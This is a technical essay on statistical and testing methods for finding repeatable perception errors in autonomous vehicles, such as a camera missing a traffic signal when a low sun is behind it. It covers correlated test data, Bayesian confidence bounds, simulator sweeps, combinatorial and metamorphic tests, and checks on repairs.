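Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that data from autonomous vehicles can cluster by route and weather. Encounters on the same route in the same hour share much of their configuration, so each one adds less information than a random encounter would. If n encounters come in batches of m, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

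n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Medical researchers use this formula for trials that recruit patients in groups. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* gives the example of a trial with 50 referrals from each medical practice, where a correlation of only 0.019 nearly doubles the number of patients needed.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical test of 100,000 clean encounters in batches of 100:

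| Correlation within a batch | Effective sample | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | about 50,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | about 9,200 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | about 1,980 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With a correlation of 1, the effective sample is simply the number of batches, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* points out.

To check the result for a correlation of 0.5, suppose that the system misses half the encounters in a few bad batches and none elsewhere. One bad batch would almost certainly have revealed the error, so a clean test means that none of the 1,000 batches was bad. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of all batches could still be bad, so the overall miss rate could be half that, or 0.15 per cent. The bound could be lower if the difficulty of batches varied more gradually. It is about 0.06 per cent under the beta-binomial model,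 a common way to describe such variation.

A tester who has seen no failures cannot calculate ρ from failure data and has to assume a value or estimate it from something else, such as the detector's confidence scores. The formula also assumes that the batches are independent. If all 1,000 batches come from the same 20 routes at the same hours, and each route either always or never triggers the error, the effective sample size is 20 and the upper bound is about 14 per cent.

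Counting the wrong unit can inflate a sample in the same way. Salako and Muhammad illustrate their method with an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, software that can overrule the planned manoeuvre. The distances in their sample entries imply about ten decisions a second during a single approach. At that rate, 50,000 decisions cover about 83 minutes of driving. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that successive decisions may depend on one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

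### A test campaign from September to March

Correcting for correlation doesn't help if the test cars never encounter the configuration that causes the error. Suppose a company tests every day from 1 September to 31 March on the road at 40° north that heads 280°. The sun's declination falls from about 8° north to 23.4° south, then returns to about 4° north. It never reaches 10.9° north, where the low sun is directly behind the traffic signal. Testing starts four days after the August window closes and ends two weeks before the April window opens, so adding cars or daily miles would not expose them to that configuration.

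On that road, the sun spends about six hours a year within 2° of the road's direction and between 3° and 7° above the horizon. If the sky were always clear and cars passed the signal evenly around the clock, about 0.07 per cent of encounters would happen in that light. A system that missed the signal every time in that light could complete 100,000 encounters between September and March without a failure. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.003 per cent on the failure rate, less than a twentieth of the true rate.

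The training data may have the same gap. If the company also trains its detector on images from these drives, the detector has never been trained on images of the sun behind that signal, and the test cannot reveal the weakness.

The campaign lasts seven months but covers only about two thirds of the sun's range of declination, most of it twice. A campaign from one solstice to the next covers the whole range in six months and includes either the April window (December to June) or the August window (June to December).

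Even then, a test car has to pass at the right time. Suppose it passes the signal once every evening, at a random time within a three-hour period, and half the evenings are clear. Its chance of meeting the 20-minute alignment in sunshine is 1 in 18 on any one evening, and only about 40 per cent over the nine days of the window.

A half-year campaign would also test the signal only when the trees are nearly bare or only when they are in full leaf. A full-year campaign would cover both conditions, but only one year's weather.

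### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation uses no prior knowledge of the car, although engineers usually have reasons for confidence before they test it on a public road. In Bayesian inference, an assessor can use those reasons to assign a prior probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities as test results arrive. But few assessors can justify a complete set of prior probabilities, and the conclusion depends heavily on them when a test produces no failures.

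In 2011 Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system meets its target. The method then gives the lowest final confidence that any set of prior probabilities consistent with that belief can produce.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent belongs to a car that is only just worse than human drivers, because testing takes longest to expose such a car. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Clean miles raise the odds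 slowly, and the number required is

ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million

where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two cars' death rates per mile. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the car needs 476 million clean miles. The saving compared with RAND's 275 million therefore comes from the assessor's prior confidence. A review, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), likewise concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving.

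Zhao and colleagues also consider cases where conditions change after the test, such as when a car is tested in summer and used in winter. In one example, a car moves to a second city after 69 million clean miles in the first. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, another 19 million clean miles are enough. At 80 per cent confidence, it takes 170 million. Applying the September-to-March results to April would require similar confidence that April is no more dangerous, which is hard to justify if nobody has tested the car with the sun behind a signal.

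These calculations still assume that each mile's result is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic". Their model adds the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this probability is higher than the overall failure rate, both failures and successes come in runs. In the extreme case, the first result repeats forever, so a million failure-free miles provide no more evidence than one.

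Even slight doubt that test results are independent can limit the confidence that testing provides. Let a be the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults, and d the probability that results come in runs. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, the conservative confidence after testing cannot exceed about a / (a + d). With a = 0.9 and d = 0.05, that limit is just below 95 per cent, however long the test lasts.

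It is more realistic to assume that a car's software certainly has some faults. Under that assumption, conservative confidence first rises as the car drives more miles without a failure, then falls towards zero. After enough miles, even a very good car should have failed at least once, so a perfect record increasingly suggests that the results are not independent. In some cases, the assessor is more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because the failures show that the results can vary.

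The worst case is probably too pessimistic for a fleet that drives many different roads in changing weather, because one good result does not guarantee the next. It better describes a test campaign that stays in harmless conditions. Salako and Muhammad attribute long runs without failures to such persistent conditions. Seven months without the sun behind the signal would be an example.

### Many rare hazards

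Koopman reaches a similar conclusion about mileage without questioning independence. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles on average. He then asks what their developers would learn from a billion miles of testing:

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different hazards | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each hazard appears once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
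| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Hazards found | practically all | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | far longer, if the repairs work | 1.01 million miles |

Both cars have the same failure rate during the test, but repairs barely reduce the second car's rate. Its hazards could all be repeatable errors with an r(c) of 1, each in a configuration so rare that few test cars ever meet it. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) summarises a position paper, which warns that such a distribution could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by test driving and fixing the failures they find.

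The argument depends on each hazard needing its own repair. If low sun hides the signal at thousands of different junctions, a single improvement to the camera or the training data might remove all of those hazards. Koopman also did not measure how real hazards are distributed, and one slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

A later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that ordinary things, such as heavy parkas in summer or leaves on deciduous trees in winter, can be hazards if the training data lack them. It also expresses doubt that retraining always works, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses.

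### What mileage does establish

Test driving can rule out frequent failures within a few million miles, and it can reveal hazards that nobody would have thought to include in a planned test. Developers can also use the surprises they have seen to estimate the probability that the next one will be new. The standard Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the share of surprises that have occurred only once. It is close to zero for Koopman's first car and about 99 per cent for his second, so their developers could tell the two situations apart even though the failure rates are equal.

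Mileage is most informative once a fleet drives its normal routes all year. The cars then meet each configuration as often as they do in service, so the average crash rate reflects how often repeatable errors cause crashes. The low crash rate per mile that Teoh and colleagues measured for Waymo is evidence of this kind. It applies to the places and period studied, and a single junction that is dangerous for 20 minutes on a few evenings a year would hardly change the rate.

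Testing a configuration that engineers already suspect takes much less driving. If a car passed the signal 300 times with the sun behind it and detected it every time, the upper bound on r(c) would be about 1 per cent, provided that the passes varied as much as they would in normal service.

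## Tests that expose repeatable errors

Engineers can create a configuration they suspect causes errors in a simulator or on a test drive, and run it as often as they like, instead of waiting for it to turn up on the road. Deciding which configurations to create is harder.

### Repeated trials

A single run shows whether a system failed in a configuration, but not whether it would fail there again. In a repeated trial, engineers run each configuration several times with the small variations of normal driving, such as a few centimetres' difference in the car's path. Without those variations, a deterministic network would produce the same result every time, so the extra runs would add no information.

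Suppose engineers run each of 100 configurations ten times and count ten misses in the 1,000 runs. The average miss rate is 1 per cent, wherever the misses occur. Misses spread over ten configurations look random, but if all ten occur in one configuration, the error is almost certainly repeatable, because ten random misses would all fall in the same configuration about 4 times in 10²².

Most results fall between these extremes. The variance of a single run's outcome has two parts:

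F(1 − F) = Var(r) + E[r(1 − r)]

The first part is the variation between configurations, and the second is the variation within them. System R has only the second part and System S only the first. To estimate how likely a miss is to repeat, let k be the number of runs per configuration and mᵢ the number of misses in configuration i:

repeat probability ≈ Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) / [(k − 1) Σ mᵢ]

This measure is 1 if one configuration has all ten misses and 0 if ten configurations have one each. If one configuration has five misses and five others have one each, it is 0.22, or 22 times the average miss rate.

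Ten runs give only a rough estimate of r(c) for any single configuration. If all ten are misses, r(c) is at least 0.74 with 95 per cent confidence, and if none are, it could still be as high as 0.26.

For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. The car's driving software used a front camera, lidar and a speedometer. In 124 scenarios, the car committed the same violations, or none, in all ten runs. In the other 96, the result varied, and 46 of those had at least three different outcomes.

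Much of this variation came from the simulator. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs with the same settings diverged within the first three sets of sensor data. In one scenario, another car sometimes accelerated ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one. A driving system that always fails when a car cuts in ahead of it would seem to fail at random in such a test. Engineers should therefore group runs by what happened in them rather than by their settings.

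The number of red lights the car ran hardly varied between runs, while the number of collisions with other vehicles varied a good deal. This suggests that tests with fixed objects are more reproducible, although the red-light count would also hardly vary if the car almost never ran one. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with different driving software, gave varying results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

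### Injecting misses

A repeatable failure to detect an object is dangerous only if the car cannot recover from it. Engineers can test whether the car recovers by giving its planning software a list of objects with some deleted, instead of using camera images.

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) set the share of time an object is missing separately from the average length of each gap. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light, and the team ran each experiment at least 30 times. If an object is missing for a share s of the time, in gaps averaging d seconds, the car sees it for an average of d(1 − s)/s seconds between gaps. With s at 10 per cent, gaps of 0.2 seconds come 1.8 seconds apart and gaps of 5 seconds come 45 seconds apart. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, but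 a 5-second gap can last for a whole approach.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues compared 9,661 simulated junction crossings that had injected errors to 8,695 that had none. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and growing errors in objects' direction all made collisions significantly more likely. Growing errors in objects' position reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. Such experiments help engineers decide which errors to look for first, but they cannot show which obstacles or lighting conditions would cause an error, because the engineers inject every error themselves.

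### Sweeping the sun around an obstacle

To find where the sun causes a miss, engineers can model a real site in a simulator and move only the sun. They should first discard positions the sun never reaches. The formula that converts a position in the sky into a pair of dates gives a declination for each combination of elevation and azimuth, and the sun's declination never goes beyond 23.4° north or south. This limit rules out about 60 per cent of the sky at every latitude.

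For the hypothetical signal at 40° north on the road that heads 280°, a grid of sun positions in 2° steps, from azimuth 250° to 310° and from elevation 1° to 19°, has 310 points. The sun can reach 218 of them, and nearly every one of those corresponds to two dates and a time of day, so a map of the failures also shows when they could occur.

With ten runs per point, the sweep takes 2,180 runs. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in the CARLA simulator. At that speed, one computer would need about 20 days. The sweep should take less time because each run covers only a single approach to a signal, and several computers can share the work.

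The main series of the sweep by Vassilev and colleagues had no positions with the sun low above the horizon. If its three azimuths are compass directions, two of the six daytime positions put the sun due north, where it never appears in daylight at latitude 40° north.

Random sampling of sun positions also wastes most runs on light from the side or from behind. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which deals with a spacecraft camera, avoids this by sampling views towards the sun separately from views away from it. In the views towards the sun, the sun stays within 30° of the horizon.

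A sweep can miss an error that occurs only at an exact alignment. The sun's disc is only half a degree wide, so a grid with steps of 2° may never place it directly behind a signal's housing. A sweep also cannot reveal an error that depends on an object missing from the test scene, such as a school bus in front of the sun.

### Covering combinations of factors

Most errors depend on more than the sun. Suppose engineers want to vary solar elevation, the sun's direction relative to the road, the type of obstacle, the cloud cover and the car's speed, with four levels for each. Testing every combination takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs. Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that, for any few factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once.

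For pairs of factors, 16 runs are enough. Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and one run covers a combination for all ten pairs at the same time. But three factors have 64 combinations, of which 16 runs can cover at most a quarter. The table gives the smallest possible test for each level of coverage and the chance that it includes one particular combination:

| Every combination of | Runs | A given combination of three factors | of four factors | of all five factors | Time at 13 minutes per run |
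|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 16 | 25% | 6% | 2% | 3.5 hours |
| Three factors | 64 | 100% | 25% | 6% | 14 hours |
| Four factors | 256 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 2.3 days |
| Five factors | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 days |

An error might occur only when four conditions coincide: the sun is low, it is straight ahead, it is behind a traffic signal, and the sky is clear. The 16-run test has a 1 in 16 chance of including that combination, while the 256-run test is certain to include it.

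Software can construct these tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools and gives an example with two factors at three levels and two at two levels. Nine runs cover all the permitted pairs, while the full set has 36 combinations. A rule in the example forbids certain combinations, and a tester would use such a rule to exclude impossible sun positions.

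*WM-Cov* (2026) measures how thoroughly a set of simulated drives tests a car by combining the coverage of single features with the coverage of pairs. It includes pairs on the grounds that driving failures often result from interactions between context and behaviour. By the same reasoning, it could still miss errors that occur only when three or more features combine.

What a pairwise test guarantees depends on how engineers divide a situation into factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about pictures. If "sun position" is one factor with 16 values, the test must combine every position with every obstacle, which takes at least 64 runs. Splitting it into elevation and direction allows a test of 16 runs, but no longer guarantees all those combinations. *M³-Test* also compares reduced tests with a complete set of runs to find which failures they miss. Engineers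 could do the same for one junction before relying on a smaller test elsewhere.

Even testing every combination of the chosen levels can miss errors that occur between those levels. If the four sun directions are 90° apart, all 1,024 runs can miss an error that occurs only when the sun is within 2° of the road's direction. Placing several levels close to the direction of travel is better.

### Changing only the light

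A metamorphic test checks whether a detector's answers for two related pictures follow a known rule, so nobody has to supply the correct answer for every picture, as most tests require. For example, if engineers add glare to a picture of a red signal, the signal is still red and in the same place, so the detector should give the same answer for both pictures.

In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the detection of traffic signals. They altered real photographs in 12 ways, including lens flare, overexposure, fog and motion blur, and tested four detection networks on two collections of images. The networks' average score, which reflects both missed signals and false alarms, fell by 39.8 per cent on the altered pictures. This figure covers all the changes together, so it does not measure the effect of glare alone.

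Each picture took an average of 0.88 seconds to produce, far less than a simulated drive. However, the people who checked the altered pictures found 27.9 per cent of them unnatural. Lu and colleagues added the flare as a layer in Adobe Photoshop, so it may look right without matching what a given camera records at a given sun angle.

The rule also has to be correct. A change of light should not change what the car detects, but it may rightly change how the car drives. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses a rule that a car should slow down when day changes to night. *AutoMT* (2025) gives the example of a rule that adding a green light should not change a car's speed, which does not hold when the car is stationary and should start moving. For a test of glare, "the car must still stop for the red signal"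 is a safer rule than "the car must drive exactly as before".

Metamorphic tests can miss the most repeatable errors, because a detector that overlooks an object in both pictures gives the same answer twice and passes. Model A, which never detected the inflatable dummy, could have passed a test that changed only the light. Software that searches recorded drives for detected objects that vanish between two frames or appear in only one of two cameras also misses objects that were never detected.

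### Searching for failures

Engineers can also use earlier results to choose what to test next. *ISS-Scenario* (Li, Qin and Widdershoven, 2024) describes a tool for doing this in CARLA. The tool can pick scenarios at random or use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most dangerous scenarios found so far, combines and alters their settings, and runs the new versions. The tool logs each test so that developers can replay failures.

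A search for failures works well if performance gets worse gradually. Suppose a car detects a signal from 80 metres away when the sun is 10° to one side, from 50 metres at 5° and not at all at 1°. The search can follow the shrinking distance to the failure. If the car detects the signal from 80 metres at every angle except one, there is no trend to follow, and the search is little better than random sampling.

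Once a search has found a failure, engineers can locate its boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a passing condition and a failing one. If the car detects the signal with the sun 10° to one side and misses it with the sun straight ahead, they test at 5°, then at 2.5° or 7.5° depending on the result. Six steps narrow the interval to about 0.16°. On the 280° road in April, the low sun's direction shifts by that much in about a third of a day, so 60 runs (six steps of ten runs each) would locate one edge of the date window to within a day.

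Searches also find failures that occur by chance. If a car misses 1 per cent of encounters at random, a search that runs 1,000 configurations once each will find about ten failures, none of which is likely to recur. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of the failures its search found in Baidu's Apollo driving software were not completely reproducible, mainly because Apollo did not behave the same way each time. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied how unstable simulations affect such searches. Rerunning the same tests could materially change the number of failures detected, according to a summary of that study in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026).

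Valle and colleagues used delta debugging to find which parts of a failed test caused the failure. This method removes parts of the test and runs it again. If the test still fails, the removed parts were unnecessary. The process ends when removing any remaining part makes the failure disappear. Because results vary between runs, the researchers repeated tests and compared the results statistically. In trials on a lift control system and a simulated mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

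If a car misses a traffic signal in a test, engineers could repeat the test without the other cars, the pedestrians and the first part of the route. If the car still misses the signal with only the road and the low sun left, they have a simple configuration to test further. They cannot use the share of failures in a search for failures to estimate how often the car will fail in service, because most of the runs are under conditions chosen to be difficult.

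### Finding groups of pictures with many errors

A company with a large collection of labelled pictures can look for repeatable errors without creating new pictures. Software represents each picture as a list of numbers taken from inside a neural network, so that similar pictures have similar lists. It then looks for groups of similar pictures in which the detector makes many errors. A person inspects each group and tries to name what its pictures have in common, such as pedestrians in front of a bright sky.

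In 2022 Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues at Stanford University tested Domino, a method for finding groups of inputs on which a model often makes errors, on 1,235 such groups that they had defined in advance. It identified 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The groups came from general photographs, medical images and medical recordings, so the success rate for driving could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that failing to find a problem group is weak evidence that none exists.

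Some groups of pictures have high error rates only by chance. Suppose the software examines 10,000 groups of 50 pictures, each showing one object, and the detector misses 1 per cent of objects at random. About 16 groups will contain at least four misses, which is at least eight times the average rate. Engineers should therefore look for high-error groups in one part of the data and check them in another part, preferably from different drives.

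Errors caused by sunlight are easier to find if testers calculate the sun's elevation and its angle to the direction of travel for every picture. Software can then sort pictures by those angles as well as by appearance. This takes very little work if the camera records its time, position and heading. But if the company has no pictures from the April window, sorting will not reveal the error.

### Simulated glare and real glare

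A simulator may produce glare too weakly, too strongly or at the wrong angles. Real flare varies with the lens and windscreen. Many simulators use formulas that create a convincing picture for a human viewer but may not reproduce how an image sensor saturates.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that fully simulated camera input was a poor match for real input. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with simulated elements, was closer to real input for both cameras and lidar. The comparison covered perception of obstacles and lanes in general, so the gap for glare could be larger or smaller.

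A small error in simulated glare can greatly change a forecast. On the 280° road, each date window lasts about nine days if the camera misses only when the sun is within 2° of the road's direction, as in the simulator, but about 27 days if the real camera misses within 6°. A company that kept its cars off the road for only the nine forecast days would leave them exposed for most of the real window.

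Running a test in several simulators is a safeguard against faults that only one of them has. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests that produce the same outcome in different simulators, on the assumption that those results are more reliable. This does not help if all the simulators simplify glare in the same way, much as separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs.

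Real pictures provide a better check. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) cites GLARE, a dataset for detecting traffic signs in sun glare. For a specific vehicle, engineers can photograph the same signal with the vehicle's own camera at about 20 measured sun angles, then recreate each picture in the simulator. It is most useful to compare the angles at which the detector fails on the real and simulated pictures, because two pictures that look alike to a person can still produce different detector results.

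### Driving when glare is due

A road trial can test the prediction directly. Engineers calculate the date window, check the skyline and wait for a clear evening. On the 280° road, where the alignment lasts 10 to 20 minutes, a test car that takes four minutes to circle back could approach the signal about four times on an average evening. If half of the nine evenings are clear, the car could make about 18 passes in total.

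If r(c), the probability that the car misses the signal on a pass under conditions c, is 0.9, two passes have a 99 per cent chance of exposing the error. If the car detects the signal on all 18 passes, r(c) is below about 0.15 with 95 per cent confidence. Both figures assume that the passes are independent.

The engineers also need comparison passes, for example with the sun 15° higher or at the same hour on a cloudy evening. If the car misses the signal on those passes too, glare is not the cause. Cummings and colleagues timed their motorway runs in a similar way.

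On a test track, the engineers don't have to wait for April. With a portable signal and enough room to drive in any direction, they can line the signal up with the sun for about 20 minutes on any clear evening. However, the track lacks the real junction's buildings, trees and lane markings, which may be part of the cause. On a public road, a human driver should control the car while the software only records what it would have done, although the driver will face the same glare.

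### Grouping incidents and closing roads

Some repeatable errors will go undetected in all these tests, so a company also has to look for them in service. Accidents are too rare to be the only source of evidence, but late detections are more common and often easy to find automatically. If a car first detects a stationary lorry from 20 metres away, the lorry was almost certainly there in the preceding frames, and the software can mark those frames as misses.

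To group these events, the company needs more detail than a label such as "weather" gives. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) divide the factors that contribute to incidents into three categories and 15 classes. They began with 588 records of automated-vehicle crashes and tested the finished scheme on 117 further reports from California. Shared categories make incidents easier to compare. For errors related to sunlight, each record also needs the place, the direction of travel, the sun's position and the software version.

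The company should then compare each group of incidents with uneventful encounters in the same conditions. Suppose its cars detected a signal late on 3 of 40 passes with a low sun ahead (7.5 per cent) and on 2 of 20,000 other passes (0.01 per cent). The low-sun group has only one more incident, but its much higher rate deserves investigation.

While engineers investigate, the company can keep its cars away from the configuration. It does not yet know how closely the sun has to line up with the road, so the first restriction should be wide. On the 280° road, it could stop westbound trips whenever the sky is clear and the sun is within 10° of the road's direction and less than 15° above the horizon. The restriction would apply for about 140 hours a year if every evening were clear. If tests later show that the error occurs only when the sun is within 2° of the road's direction and between 3°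 and 7° above the horizon, the company could reduce the restriction to about six hours a year.

The detour also needs checking, because a parallel street has the same heading and the same low sun. Moving traffic one block over, as in Manhattan, may therefore lead to the same error there. A route that approaches the junction from another direction is better. Restrictions by place and hour also do little about errors triggered by a moving obstacle, such as a school bus or a towed vehicle, because it can create the same conditions on any street.

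### Checking a repair

A car can pass the test it originally failed without being fully repaired. The engineers may have corrected the map at only one junction, as Tesla may have done in Joppa, or trained the network on pictures so similar to the failure that it has learned to handle only those pictures.

The first check is to repeat the original configuration enough times to show that the repair worked. If r(c) was 0.9 before the repair, it takes 32 runs without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that r(c) has fallen by at least nine tenths. After only ten clean runs, the car could still be missing the signal a quarter of the time.

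The next check covers nearby configurations. Engineers can shift the sun a few degrees in each direction, raise or lower the signal, change its distance, or replace it with a different model. Testing 12 variations with 32 runs each takes 384 runs, or about three and a half days on one computer at 13 minutes per run. Several variations should stay secret from the engineers who make the repair, so that they cannot tune the software to those cases.

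Suppose that before the repair, the car missed the signal in nine of ten runs with the sun within 2° of the signal, and never with the sun 4° away. After the repair, it never misses within 2° but misses in six of ten runs at 4°. The car now passes the original test every time, although the repair has only moved the error to a different sun position. On the 280° road, the repair would also have changed the dates when the car is likely to miss the signal.

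In the *TigAug* experiments, retraining the networks with altered pictures added to the training data raised their score on altered test pictures by 67.5 per cent. If both percentages are relative, this brought the score back to roughly its level on the original photographs. But the training and test pictures contained the same kinds of artificial effects, so a repair for real glare needs to be tested in real glare. It also needs a test in ordinary light to check that performance there has not worsened.

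The company should keep the original test and its variations, and rerun them after every update. A test shortened by delta debugging is especially suitable because it runs faster and tends to fail more consistently if the error returns.

The following table matches the methods to the errors that they are most likely to find:

| Method | Errors it finds | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | Misses that recur in a chosen configuration | Anything in a configuration that nobody chose |
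| Injected misses | Misses from which the car cannot recover | The obstacle or light that would cause the miss |
| Sun sweep | Failures tied to the sun's position at one site | Very exact alignments; causes absent from the scene |
| Combinatorial test | Failures that need a few factors together | Larger combinations; values between the levels |
| Metamorphic test | Detections that change with the light | Objects missed in every light |
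| Adaptive search | Failures that develop gradually as conditions change | Isolated failures with no warning trend |
| Subgroup discovery | Common features of errors in existing data | Conditions absent from the data |
| Timed road trial | Real failures at a predicted place and time | Failures on other dates or at other places |
| Incident grouping | Errors that recur in service | Errors that have not yet left a record |
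| Repair check | Errors that remain or have moved nearby | New errors in unrelated configurations |
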